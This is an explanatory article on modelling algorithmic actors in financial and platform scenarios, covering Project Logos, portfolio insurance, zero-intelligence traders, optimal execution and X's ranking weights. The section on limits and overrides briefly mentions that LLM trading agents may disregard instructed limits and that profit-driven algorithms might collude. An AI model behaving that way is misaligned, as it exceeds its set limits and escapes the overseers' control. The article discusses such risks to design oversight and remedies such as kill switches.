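# Algorithmic Actors in Scenario Models: How Their Decisions, Objectives and Hard Limits Are Represented

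## What an algorithmic actor in a scenario model is

An algorithmic actor is an automated system that a scenario model represents as taking actions of its own. A scenario model works out how events could unfold from stated starting conditions and the responses of several actors. It can run on a computer or be played by people, like a war game. Trading programs, pricing programs and the systems that order social media feeds now appear in these models alongside banks and households, and model builders have to decide how to describe them. In June 2026 the Bank of England took up that task with the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. Their effort, Project Logos, will put LLM agents in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market. An LLM agent is a large language model given a role, information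 and the power to act.

BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) plans to compare simulated asset managers that follow fixed rules with others that are LLM agents, and to observe how the LLM agents interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints over time. The concern is that if many firms build on the same few language models, they could make similar decisions and might all sell at once. A BIS poster for the project also lists the aims of studying how such agents amplify stress and testing interventions on their behaviour, with a proof of concept and a report to follow. No results have appeared so far. BIS lists the project as ongoing, and Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) still reported it as work in progress on 27 November.

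Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told a European Central Bank forum on 30 June that the simulations should help to establish which aspects of an agent's design could drive herding, in which traders buy or sell together and push prices further than any of them would alone (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). As possible remedies, Breeden suggested that agents' objective functions, the formulas for what they try to increase or reduce, might include public policy aims, and that markets might need guardrails comparable to circuit breakers (rules that pause trading when prices move too far or too fast) or kill switches (mechanisms that cancel a system's orders and stop it from sending more). Breeden also asked whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough. They might not be, even if every agent in them were well designed. In an April letter to Parliament's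 Treasury Committee, Breeden had given objective functions as the only example of a remedy that the simulations might explore (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

All of this requires a description of the agent. To find out which part of an agent's design causes herding, a researcher needs a design whose parts can be changed one at a time.

### Models and actors

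The Bank already has experience of scenario models that people play. Breeden described stress exercises that run over several rounds to study how market participants behave as they learn what the others have done. Project Logos is instead an agent-based model, a simulation in which each actor follows its own rule and the overall result comes from their interaction. Any crash in such a model arises from that interaction and is not scripted. Central banks use these models well beyond trading, and *Agent based modeling at central banks* covers households, monetary policy and the regulation of financial institutions.

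Neither family predicts well, and most people who use them don't claim otherwise. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, convene a group of practitioners and academics on AI in finance. Its members warned against trying to forecast specific outcomes and preferred wargaming for exploring how things might fail, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). The Treasury Committee wanted something more formal and had pressed the Bank for AI-specific stress tests. By October the Bank was considering one, as Claims Journal reported in *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

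"Actor" is a broader term than "agent", and modellers adopted it partly to include institutions. Döll, Döll and Bots (2013), in *Semi-quantitative actor-based modelling as a tool to assess the drivers of change*, studied synthetic chemicals in rivers. Their method suits about ten to twenty actors, each an institution or a group, such as "water suppliers" or "consumers". They avoided "agent" because computer scientists use it for autonomous agents in general, whereas these were social actors who also helped build the model.

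Each actor in that model has a map of the situation as it perceives it, made up of its possible actions, the effects it expects from them, and its goals. An action can change by one of seven amounts, from a large decrease to a large increase, so an actor with N actions has up to 7^N strategies. The software evaluates them all and keeps the one with the highest utility, a score for how well the outcome meets the actor's goals. In the simplest illustration, a consumer has one action, buying sustainable products, and one goal, more environmental protection. A large decrease in these purchases scores −1, and a medium increase scores 0.5.

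The modeller also chooses what the actors can observe. Döll and colleagues let them respond to one another's actions but not to changes in the river. This restriction may do little harm in a study of chemical policy, but it would invalidate a market model, because most traders watch for changes in price.

### What the modeller has to fill in

A modeller specifies seven things about an algorithmic actor: what it observes, what it can do, its decision procedure, its objective, its constraints, its speed, and who can override it. The decision procedure is the rule, calculation or learned policy that turns what the system observes into what it does. Sometimes nobody can write this procedure down in readable form, as with a trading network that passes its inputs through hidden layers of weighted connections and outputs a tradeable order. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's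 Financial Policy Committee, discussed this example in a 2024 speech, which Regulation Tomorrow summarised in *BoE speech monsters in the deep* (2024).

A portfolio insurer is at the other extreme, since its procedure fits on one line. The insurer is a fund that promises its client two things, a share in any rise of the stock market and a floor below which the client's assets will not fall. It holds

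shares = k × (assets − floor)

and keeps the rest in cash. The difference between assets and floor is the cushion, and k is a multiplier that the fund chooses. Take assets of £100 million, a floor of £80 million and k = 3. The cushion is 20, so the fund holds 60 in shares and 40 in cash.

Now shares fall by 10%. The holding is worth 54 and total assets are 94. The cushion has shrunk to 14, which makes the target 3 × 14 = 42, so the fund sells 12. In general, a loss of L reduces the holding by L and the target by k × L, so the fund must sell (k − 1) × L, which is zero only when k = 1. Here L is 6 and k is 3, which gives the sale of 12. After a 10% rise, the same calculation gives a purchase of 12.

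The model needs a market to show how the sale affects the price. Many exchanges run a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when a bid is at least as high as an ask. The order book lists the unmatched bids and asks. Suppose the shares stood at £100 before the fall and stand at £90 now, so that the fund has about 133,000 to sell. Suppose too that the book holds bids for 50,000 shares at each of three prices: £89.90, £89.50 and £88. The fund's order uses up the bids at the two higher prices and most of those at £88. It raises £11.9 million instead of the £12 million assumed in the rule, and the last trade is at £88. At that price the remaining shares are worth less, the cushion drops from 14 to just under 13, and the fund has to sell about £2.2 million more.

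The formula has no term for that second fall. The fund's objective is to keep its holding on target, and it leaves out the effect of the fund's own selling on the price. This omission hardly matters for one small fund in a deep market. But when many funds use the same rule, each one's sales lower the price that all the others observe, a feedback loop that simulations of the 1987 crash were designed to reproduce. Whether the rounds of selling fade or build depends on how many bids are waiting, so even a perfect description of the fund would not be enough to predict which happens.

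How quickly the fund reacts also affects whether it can keep its promise to the client. If prices moved without jumps and the fund could trade at every instant at the quoted price, falling prices would shrink the cushion but never eliminate it. But a fund that checks its position once a day can lose the whole cushion between checks. With k = 3, this happens if shares fall by more than a third. After a fall of 40%, for example, the 60 in shares is worth 36, total assets are 76, and the client is below the floor.

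The same entries also fit a recommender, a very different system that chooses and orders what each user of a platform sees. The table below describes a typical case of each system.

| Entry | Portfolio insurer | Feed recommender |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | Share price, value of its assets, the floor | The available posts; what each user has clicked, watched and skipped |
| What it can do | Buy or sell shares for cash | Choose posts and put them in order |
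| Decision procedure | Restore the holding to k times the cushion | Score each post for this user, then sort by score |
| Objective | Keep the holding on target | Raise a measure of how users respond |
| Constraints | No borrowing to buy shares | No posts that moderators have taken down |
| Speed | Daily, hourly or continuous checks | A fraction of a second whenever a user opens the feed |
| Who can override it | The fund's manager; the exchange, by halting trade | The platform's staff; in part the user, by switching to a feed in date order |

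The recommender has a problem similar to the missing price effect. Users can only click on what it has shown them, so its record of their tastes partly reflects its own earlier recommendations. If a modeller gives simulated users fixed tastes and lets the recommender discover them, the entry for what the system observes leaves this problem out.

### Three levels of objective

The objective is the entry most likely to be wrong, because the word can mean three things. The designer's goal is what the people who built or deployed the system want from it. The system objective is the measurable quantity they built or trained it to raise or lower. The modelled objective is the quantity the scenario's author assumes the system pursues.

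The designer's goal for the portfolio insurer is that the client shares in the gains and never ends up with less than 80. The system objective is only to reduce the gap between the holding and its target to zero. A fund can do that perfectly at every check and still break the floor, as the 40% fall showed, or sell into a market where its own orders have used up the bids. The difference between the designer's goal and the system objective can therefore cause errors even if no one models the fund.

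A model's author can also introduce error when translating the system objective into the modelled objective. An economist might represent the fund as an investor who weighs risk against expected return. After a 10% fall, such an investor might decide that shares had become cheap and buy some. The fund in the example sells 12 shares regardless of whether they are cheap, so the simulated market would have a buyer in place of a seller.

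With a recommender, both errors are harder to spot. A platform's managers may want users to find the service worth coming back to, which is difficult to measure, so the engineers use an objective proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, such as clicks or viewing time. If the engineers trained the recommender on a mixture of signals, an author who assumes that it maximises viewing time has added a second proxy to theirs. The utility scores in Döll and colleagues' river study are also modelled objectives. The scores rest on the assumption that each actor picks the strategy it judges best, which is convenient but doubtful for consumers.

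A good model keeps the gap between what the designers want and what the system pursues, because that gap exists in the world. The author should try to close the other gap, between what the system pursues and what the author assumes it pursues, since this is only an error in the model. A scenario in which the insurer simply "protects its client" does the reverse, and so leaves out the behaviour that makes the fund a hazard to everyone else. Breeden's suggestion about public policy aims concerns the system objective. For the insurer, it might mean adding a charge for moving the price, which the author could test only if the model already had the original objective right.

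### Limits and overrides

In the speech, Hall also raised the possibility that an unconstrained drive for profit could lead trading algorithms to collude or to destabilise markets. The usual remedy is to impose hard or soft constraints. A hard constraint is a limit that the system cannot exceed, however much doing so would advance its objective. A soft constraint is a limit that the system can exceed, either by incurring a penalty or after a warning.

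The portfolio insurer needs a hard constraint once its assets pass £120 million, because the formula then gives a target larger than the whole fund. At £130 million the target is £150 million, but a ban on borrowing caps the holding at £130 million regardless of the target. A soft constraint might be a desk limit of £10 million on a day's sales, above which the risk manager receives an alert. The £12 million sale would trigger the alert but could still go ahead. The floor is a number in the formula rather than a constraint of either kind, so the assets can fall below it.

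It is harder to tell which limits are hard when the actor is an LLM agent, because a language model can misread or disregard an instruction. The Business Times article *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* reported that Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) and Microsoft had two AI agents negotiate the price of a US Treasury trade. Microsoft's treasury department described the boundaries of a satisfactory deal to its agent. BNY supplied a control layer to let authorised agents negotiate, and people approved the result. A modeller would want to know which of those limits the software enforced and which the agent had only read. The Bank of England's consortium discussed the same division as "execution boundaries", meaning controls that separate a language model's probabilistic reasoning from the deterministic actions of the surrounding system.

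In the Treasury trade, the override was a person who had to agree before anything happened, which is the common arrangement for now. A survey by the Bank and the FCA, covered by The Legal 500 in *AI In Financial Services* (2026), drew 105 full responses from financial firms. About 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. According to Business Quarter, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures may not hold for the whole sector.

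A scenario set a few years ahead probably shouldn't copy that arrangement. Breeden thought it was probably unrealistic to rely on a person for every action an agent takes, and members of the consortium doubted that human review was practical in all settings. The entries for speed and override therefore have to be consistent. If the fund in the example rebalances every minute and its manager checks it twice a day, the model should let the manager stop further selling only at those checks.

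## The view that market rules and limits matter more than how traders decide

The simplest way to model a trader's decisions is to make them random. Gode and Sunder (1993) did this in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, filling a double auction with programs that submitted random bids and asks. Barring the programs from trading at a loss was enough for the market to achieve close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. They concluded that this efficiency came largely from the structure of the auction, regardless of the traders' motives, intelligence or ability to learn.

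Scenario builders have good reason to hope that market rules and limits matter more than how traders decide. An exchange publishes its rules, but a firm keeps a profitable trading algorithm secret, as Cliff and Rollins (2020) point out in *Methods Matter*. Asking traders how they decide doesn't help much. Many say they compare the price with an asset's fundamental value, but Ladley (2012) notes in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* that they could estimate that value from dividends, a company's profile, private information or a moving average. A modeller who follows Gode and Sunder can model the auction carefully and keep the trader simple. The simple trader is also a useful control because it has no strategy, so any pattern in the simulated market must have some other cause.

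### A market of random traders

The experiment grew out of the 1987 crash, which most investigators blamed on program trading. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls doubting this and setting up a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University to find out more. The students traded by hand and then wrote programs to trade for them. When they asked for a program to compete against, Gode and Sunder wrote one with a single line of strategy. A seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and the value it placed on the unit. The theoretical equilibrium price, where supply matches demand, was $82 to $86. Prices ended up near that range, and the market captured about 99% of the possible gains, about the same as when the students traded by hand. Gode and Sunder suspected a bug in the program and spent months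 looking for it.

As Ladley describes it, the published study used markets of 12 traders, split into buyers and sellers, under five patterns of supply and demand. Each buyer had a private list of values, one for each unit it could buy, and each seller had a private list of costs. A buyer's profit was value minus price, and a seller's was price minus cost. Traders bought and sold one unit at a time. Each trade took place at the earlier of the bid and the ask, and the auction then cancelled every other quote. Sessions lasted four minutes for graduate business students and 30 seconds for the programs.

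| Traders | How they chose a price | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | Their own judgement | Close to 99% |
| Constrained random traders | At random from 1 to 200, but never at a loss | Close to 99% |
| Unconstrained random traders | At random from 1 to 200 | No more than about 90% |

Gode and Sunder called the programs zero-intelligence traders. Individual profits were also much further from their equilibrium levels among the unconstrained programs than among the constrained programs or the students. This gap tended to shrink slightly from one trading day to the next among the students, but not among the programs, which had no memory.

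### Why banning losses raises efficiency

Suppose a buyer values a unit at 100 and a seller can supply it at a cost of 60. A trade between them creates a surplus of 40 at any price in between. At a price of 70 the buyer gets 30 of the surplus and the seller 10, while at 90 the buyer gets 10 and the seller 30. If a second seller, whose cost is 120, makes the sale instead, the trade destroys 20 at any price.

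Without the ban, both sellers draw their asks from the same range and are equally likely to get the sale. The market gains 40 half the time and loses 20 the other half, for an average gain of 10 out of a possible 40. With the ban, the buyer never bids above 100 and the costly seller never asks below 120, so they cannot trade. The only possible trade is then the one that gains 40, and the traders don't need to know which trade is best for the market to reach it.

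The buyer and the cheaper seller may still take a while to trade. If the buyer bids anywhere from 0 to 100 and the seller asks anywhere from 60 to 200, a random bid has about a 6% chance of matching or exceeding a random ask. After 50 new pairs of quotes, the chance that they have traded is about 95%. Letting traders quote repeatedly therefore makes up for their lack of skill, and Sunder lists repeated rounds among the main reasons for the high efficiency.

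The ban does nothing about another kind of waste, in which a profitable trade goes to the wrong person. If a buyer who values the unit at 70 gets it from the seller whose cost is 60, nobody loses money, but the surplus is 10 and could have been 40. The auction limits this by giving priority to higher bids. Imagine one unit for sale at no cost, one buyer who values it at 1, and a crowd of rivals who each value it at some lower amount β. In a large enough crowd, somebody will bid almost exactly β. The best buyer loses the unit when its own random bid falls below β, which happens with probability β, and the market then forgoes 1 − β. The expected loss is

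β × (1 − β)

which is never more than a quarter. If β is low, displacement is costly but rare, and if β is high it is common but cheap. So ranking bids by price guarantees an average efficiency of at least 75%, whereas handing out the unit at random guarantees nothing. Sunder puts the minimum at 81% when sellers quote prices too and the auction collects everyone's quotes before matching them. No individual trader weighs a better price against the risk of missing the trade. The trade-off comes entirely from the ranking.

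### Prices need some learning

Efficiency measures whether the right people trade, which they can do even at prices away from equilibrium. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that the average price among random traders can be well away from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that the error is predictable. Cliff (2008), in *Market-Based Systems*, explains the calculation. Trades can occur only where the probability distributions of sellers' asks and buyers' bids overlap, so the overlap gives the expected price. If the overlap is symmetric around the equilibrium price, the average price will match it.

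For example, suppose every buyer values a unit at 100 and every seller has a cost of 50. Bids range from 0 to 100 and asks from 50 to 200, so they overlap between 50 and 100, and the expected price is 75. With equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price from 50 to 100 is an equilibrium, so 75 looks like convergence. If more sellers join, competition should push the price down to 50, but the expected price stays at 75 because the overlap is unchanged and random sellers do not undercut one another. Cliff and Bruten concluded that the apparent convergence in the 1993 study was an artefact of the markets that Gode and Sunder had chosen.

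Their remedy was the ZIP trader, short for "zero-intelligence plus", which adds a little learning. As Cliff (2006), in *ZIP60*, sets it out, each trader has a limit price λ, the worst it may accept, and a profit margin μ. A seller quotes

p = λ × (1 + μ)

and a buyer quotes λ × (1 − μ). After every quote in the market, the traders adjust their margins. A seller raises its margin if somebody has just traded at or above its own price, since it could have asked for more. A seller with stock left lowers its margin if a buyer's bid at or below its price has just found a taker, or if another seller's offer at or below its price has found none. Buyers follow the mirror image of these rules.

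The size of the adjustment depends on a target price τ, which the trader sets slightly above or below the latest quote, and on a learning rate β (unrelated to the β above):

change in p = β × (τ − p)

A seller with a limit of 50 and a margin of 40% quotes 70. If it observes a trade at 80, it might set a target of 81. With a learning rate of 0.3, it raises its price by 3.3 to 73.3, which increases its margin to about 47%. A momentum term blends each adjustment with earlier ones so that a single unusual trade doesn't move the price too far.

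ZIP traders matched the human data significantly more closely than random traders did. In 2001 IBM researchers put ZIP traders in markets with people. Cliff reports that the ZIP traders earned on average 1.03 times the profit they would have made at the equilibrium price, while the people earned 0.88 times theirs. The ZIP figure comes from only two experiments. So even if the auction's rules largely fix the total gains, the decision procedure affects who gets them. A modeller who wants to know which firms fail in a crisis would need to include that procedure.

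### The cancelled quotes

Gode and Sunder cancelled all other quotes after each trade, which they described as a simplification. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* (LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari, 2011) found that Gode and Sunder's result depended on this rule. Traders whose quotes are cancelled draw new random prices, so a trader who starts with a bid unlikely to be accepted gets many more chances. Without the rule, each trader in the 2011 simulation quoted once, and the quote stayed in the order book until someone took it or the session ended.

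They ran 500 simulations of each version with 200 traders, all of whom obeyed the ban on losses. Average efficiency was 91% with the cancellations and 50% without them. The worst run with cancellations, at 76%, beat the best run without them, at 68%. Clearing the book after only some of the trades could work about as well as clearing it after every trade. They preferred a rule based on a band of prices around the best quotes, partly because it better helped individual traders get the profit they would have made at the equilibrium price.

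In one way this strongly supports the view that rules matter most, because the market lost nearly half its efficiency when one rule changed and the traders stayed the same. But the 1993 auction's rule of wiping the book is unrealistic. Exchanges that use order books keep unfilled orders, and in simulations that Ladley reviews, larger books made prices steadier. Human traders can also choose to cancel a stale bid and try again. Wiping the book forced the random traders to do this, so part of the apparent effect of the market's rules came from replacing a decision that people make for themselves.

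### Whose constraint is the ban on losses?

The ban on losses raises the same problem more seriously. Gode and Sunder called it a budget constraint and treated it as "market discipline", so that the difference between their constrained and unconstrained traders measures what the market contributes. Gjerstad and Shachat argue in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that the ban is a property of the trader, which would make that difference a measure of the trader's contribution instead.

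Their argument starts with what a market's organisers can legitimately require. If a buyer arrives with an amount of money M, the organisers have good reason to require that the bid b satisfy b ≤ M, because a buyer who bids more might be unable to pay. The simulation requires b ≤ v, where v is the buyer's private value for the unit. To derive this limit from the first, the organisers would also have to ensure that M ≤ v, so that no buyer brought more money than the unit was worth to them. A buyer who has 150 but values a unit at 100 could bring only 100. The organisers have no reason to want this, and they could not enforce it. They would have to question buyers about their values, search them for cash and confiscate the excess, and a buyer could still lie.

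The difficulty is worse when a buyer can buy several units. Suppose a buyer values a first unit at 100 and a second at 80. A real budget constraint would limit total spending, presumably to 180, so the buyer could still pay 150 for the first unit and lose 50. Preventing that loss requires a separate limit for each unit, equal to the buyer's value for it, and such a limit has nothing to do with the buyer's budget.

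Gjerstad and Shachat (2002), in *The Edgeworth exchange formulation of bargaining models and market experiments*, observed that a seller already holds the unit and can hand it over at any price. A seller with a cost of 60 who accepts 40 loses 20 but can still complete the trade. Gode and Sunder's claim that traders who dealt at a loss would not have been able to settle their accounts therefore does not hold for sellers.

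The remaining ban on loss-making trades is equivalent to individual rationality, the condition that an agent attempts only trades that leave it no worse off. Gjerstad and Shachat prove this by writing each trader's utility as its cash plus the value of its goods. Buying a unit worth v at price b changes the buyer's utility by v − b, so the buyer avoids a loss exactly when b ≤ v. The "zero-intelligence" buyer therefore uses the unit's value to it to reject every offer that would make it worse off. The unconstrained traders lack this modest rationality, and their markets do worse. Gjerstad and Shachat add that economists already had a similar theorem. In 1975, Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter proved that random proposals in a simple trading process lead to an outcome that nobody can improve on without harming someone else, provided each trader proposes only what is acceptable to itself.

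Gjerstad and Shachat also reject the claim that prices converge among constrained random traders. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 among these traders and 1.70 among people. It was 1.74 in a model where traders estimate the chance that others will accept each price and choose the price with the highest expected profit. Prices among the random traders do tend to narrow within a period, as the traders with the most to gain drop out, but they scatter again when the next period begins. Gjerstad and Shachat say it would be strange to call a grain market converged if prices jumped about all day and the last trade happened to be near equilibrium.

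Sunder still defends the original reading. In 2022 he described the no-loss conditions as so weak that they are "almost indistinguishable" from the budget or settlement constraints that a market imposes. They certainly require little of the trader, but the dispute is over who enforces them. In the same paper Sunder assumes that traders "have the judgment to avoid losses", which more or less concedes that the trader enforces them. The original reading makes most sense in a laboratory, where the experimenter assigns the values and the software can use them to reject a losing bid. An ordinary exchange doesn't have traders' values, so it can't do this.

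Gjerstad and Shachat seem right about where the ban belongs, but they go too far in concluding that individual rationality is both necessary and sufficient for an efficient outcome. All the traders in LiCalzi and colleagues' simulations were individually rational, yet without the cancellations they achieved only half the possible gains. Gjerstad and Shachat's own 2002 paper also describes markets in which such traders miss good trades, for instance because the auction allows only one unit at a time. The high efficiency reported in 1993 required both traders who refused to lose money and an auction that gave them repeated chances to trade.

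For a modeller, the dispute suggests a practical test: who has the information needed to enforce the constraint?

| Constraint | Information needed to enforce it | Where it belongs in the model |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer can't bid more than its cash | Account balance | Exchange or broker |
| A seller must hold what it sells | Record of holdings | Exchange or broker |
| A buyer won't bid more than its value | The buyer's private value | Trader |
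| A seller won't ask less than its cost | The seller's private cost | Trader |
| A broker's program can't go past the client's limit price | The client's instruction | Broker's software |

Putting a rule in the wrong part of the model can change a scenario's result. If the simulated exchange enforces "nobody sells below their own valuation", it will reject the portfolio insurer's orders once the price is low enough, and the crash will stop for a reason that doesn't exist in any real market. If an exchange's rule is instead written into the traders, it won't apply to any new type of trader added later. If the fixed rules in Project Logos happened to contain a limit that the LLM agents lacked, the two would differ in both their limits and how they decide, and nobody could tell which difference had caused any herding.

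### What defenders still claim

The best surviving evidence for the view comes from a model whose traders have no private values at all, so the argument about losses doesn't apply to it. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2003), in *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, tested it on eleven stocks from the London Stock Exchange, using about six million order placements and cancellations from August 1998 to April 2000. Impatient traders in the model send market orders, which trade at once at the best available price. Patient traders post limit orders at random prices, and these wait in the book until somebody trades with them or they expire. The model predicts the spread, which is the gap between the best bid and the best ask, on a logarithmic price scale:

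spread = (μ/α) × f(σδ/μ), where f(ε) is roughly 0.28 + 1.86 × ε^(3/4)

Here μ is the rate at which market orders arrive, α the rate at which limit orders arrive at each price, δ the rate of cancellation and σ the typical size of an order. If patient traders post twice as many limit orders and nothing else changes, the spread halves. A similar formula predicts that the same change would cut the rate at which the price wanders by three quarters.

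Farmer and colleagues derived both formulas before they looked at the data. They then measured each stock's order rates and compared the predictions with the observed values. The model accounted for 96% of the variation across stocks in average spreads and 76% of the variation in how quickly prices wandered. The only free parameter was the width of the band around the best prices within which they counted orders. The sample was only eleven stocks, but *Estimation of Zero Intelligence Models by L1 Data* (2015) reported substantial predictive power for models of this family across 54 pairings of a stock with a market, especially for heavily traded stocks. More complicated versions did not predict significantly better than one with constant order rates.

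These results are impressive for traders who act at random, but they cover less than a scenario usually needs. Farmer and colleagues compare their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature but doesn't predict their future values. They accept that intelligent agents are essential for explaining the level of prices. The order rates in the formulas also come from real traders, so they already reflect whatever intelligence those traders had. The model assumes that these rates don't respond to price changes. In a panic they surely would, and the scenario's author needs a theory of how traders decide to estimate by how much. Price data from crashes are therefore a harder test of random-trader models than average spreads are.

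Defenders also use random traders to find out what a particular rule does, as Gode and Sunder did with price controls in *Double Auction Dynamics* (2003). Rules can also affect individual profits. Cliff and Rollins tested a trader called Giveaway, which can make a profit even though it quotes its own limit price and so appears to seek none. This is possible because a trade takes place at the price quoted first. If the best ask is already 80, a Giveaway buyer with a limit of 100 bids 100, pays 80 and makes 20.

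Cliff and Rollins ran 1.14 million simulated sessions, pitting six types of trader against one another in pairs. In the most realistic setting, where the equilibrium price kept moving and the traders calculated at the same time, Giveaway beat GDX, a learning algorithm from IBM, in 13,538 of 19,000 sessions and narrowly beat ZIP. Rankings like these are sensitive to how the simulator treats time. Older simulators pause the market while each trader calculates, which hides the disadvantage of being slow. When Cliff and Rollins switched from a simulator of this type to one without pauses, seven of the fifteen pairwise results reversed, so the treatment of time is one of the rules that the modeller has to get right.

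The hardest problem for defenders of this view is that real firms can change their strategies. Wright and Wellman, in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, took markets in which zero-intelligence traders had nothing to gain by switching to another of the available simple strategies. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to search a much larger set of strategies, and found some that were profitable to switch to. A market of zero-intelligence traders can therefore stop being in equilibrium once a trader uses a learning program.

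Defenders have responded by making the random trader adjustable. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Cliff, 2023) describes a trader whose strategy is a single number between −1 and +1. At 0 it is Gode and Sunder's constrained random trader. Towards one extreme it becomes more urgent and quotes closer to its limit price, until it reproduces a trader called Giveaway. Towards the other it becomes more relaxed, until it reproduces Shaver, which improves on the best quote by the smallest possible amount. In some experiments, each trader also tried different settings and kept the most profitable. The best setting depended on the other traders' settings, which were changing too. Strategies stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of interactions and then shifted, even though the auction rules stayed the same.

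## The view that an algorithm is best described by what it optimises

Economists and machine-learning researchers often describe an algorithm by the quantity it maximises or minimises. For example, the profit objective of Cliff's adjustable traders explains shifts in their strategies that the unchanging auction rules cannot explain.

The best argument for this view is that an objective can be used to predict what an algorithm will do in new situations. A record of what a program did last year covers only last year's conditions, but a modeller who knows its objective can work out which available action scores highest in any conditions and predict that one. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that the field of reinforcement learning rests on a similar assumption, that a reward function defines a task more concisely than a policy (the field's name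 for a decision procedure) and carries over better to new settings. Scenario models mostly deal with conditions that haven't occurred, so this would be a large advantage, provided the modeller can write the objective down exactly and the system optimises it well.

### Selling a large holding

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell a million shares by the end of the day. If it sells quickly, its own orders push the price down. If it sells slowly, the price may fall for other reasons while it still holds the shares. An order-execution program splits the sale into small orders to balance these risks. Bertsimas and Lo had defined the best strategy in 1998 as the one with the lowest expected cost over a fixed period. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, also took account of how uncertain that cost is. Their objective is to minimise

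expected cost + λ × variance of cost

where λ is a risk weight that the firm chooses. The course notes *Optimal Execution* write out both parts. Let X be the number of shares to sell, x the number still unsold and v the speed of selling. Then

expected cost = γX²/2 + η∫v² dt

variance of cost = σ²∫x² dt

The term γX²/2 is the cost of the lasting fall in price caused by selling X shares. It is the same for every schedule, so it does not affect which one the program chooses. The rest of the cost comes from selling fast, and η measures how strongly the price reacts to that speed. Because the speed is squared, selling everything in half the time doubles this cost. The variance depends on the price's volatility, σ, and on how many shares the fund still holds while the price moves.

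When λ is zero, the cheapest schedule is a constant speed. This version of the objective has an absurd consequence, which *Solving the Almgren Chris Model* (2024) points out: slower is always cheaper, so without a deadline the sale would take for ever. When λ is positive, the program sells faster at the start. With a deadline of T, the number of shares left at time t is

x(t) = X × sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT), where κ = √(λσ²/η)

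The hyperbolic sine, sinh, grows almost exponentially, so a larger κ moves more of the selling to the start of the day. Quadrupling λ doubles κ. The table shows the effect for κT = 0, 2 and 4, with both costs measured against those of selling at a constant speed.

| Risk weight | Sold halfway through the day | Cost of selling fast | Variance of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
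| Moderate | 68% | 1.19 | 0.66 |
| Four times as high | 87% | 2.01 | 0.37 |

Almgren and Chriss call such schedules an efficient frontier, since each has the lowest expected cost for its level of uncertainty.

If volatility doubles, κ changes as much as if the risk weight had quadrupled, so a program with a moderate weight will sell 87% of its shares by halfway through the selling period instead of 68%. It may never have sold that fast before, in which case its trading record would not show that it could. If many funds use similar programs, then on the most volatile days their sales will bunch together early in the selling period.

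The prediction also depends on the program's assumptions about the market. On a volatile day there may be fewer bids in the order book, so each sale moves the price further. If η quadruples while volatility doubles, κ stays the same and the program keeps to its usual schedule. The modeller therefore needs to know the program's estimates of σ and η and how often it updates them, as well as its objective.

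### Ranking a feed

A recommender's objective can be just as compact. For each post, a model predicts the probability p that a particular viewer will take each possible action, such as clicking or replying. The platform gives each action a weight w, and the post's score is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Suppose a click has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. Post A has a 0.30 chance of a click and a 0.05 chance of a reply, so it scores 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80. Post B has chances of 0.50 and 0.01, so it scores 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60. Post A ranks first, even though the viewer is much more likely to click on post B. Only the ratio of the weights affects the order, and post A leads whenever a reply counts for more than five clicks.

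Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the probabilities as a forecasting task and the weights as a judgment by the platform. A modeller could estimate the probabilities from user data, but has to learn the weights from the platform or guess them.

### What X has published

X is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). In the first release, in March 2023, Twitter (as X was then called) gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. A predicted reply therefore counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* noted that the release left out key parameters, the ranking model's features and the numbers the model had learned. Outsiders knew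 the weight given to a reply, but they couldn't calculate the probability that the model assigned to one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed that platforms adjust their weights often and that Twitter had already revised its file once since the release.

The next major update, in September 2025, revealed less about the objective. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the code backwards from the finished feed. They found 30 ranking weights, all with a default of 0.0 because X set the real values elsewhere, so an auditor could see which actions the system predicted but not which of them raised a post's score. In 13 places, the code that produced the feed depended on something missing from the release, such as the ranking model or the prompts that Grok, X's language model, used to label posts.

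X published a rewritten system in a separate repository on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and added the working weights on 13 August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists weights of 0.4 for a click on the post, 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for marking the post "not interested" and −234 for reporting it. With the new weights for clicks and replies, post A scores 0.12 + 0.25 = 0.37 and post B scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, so their order is unchanged.

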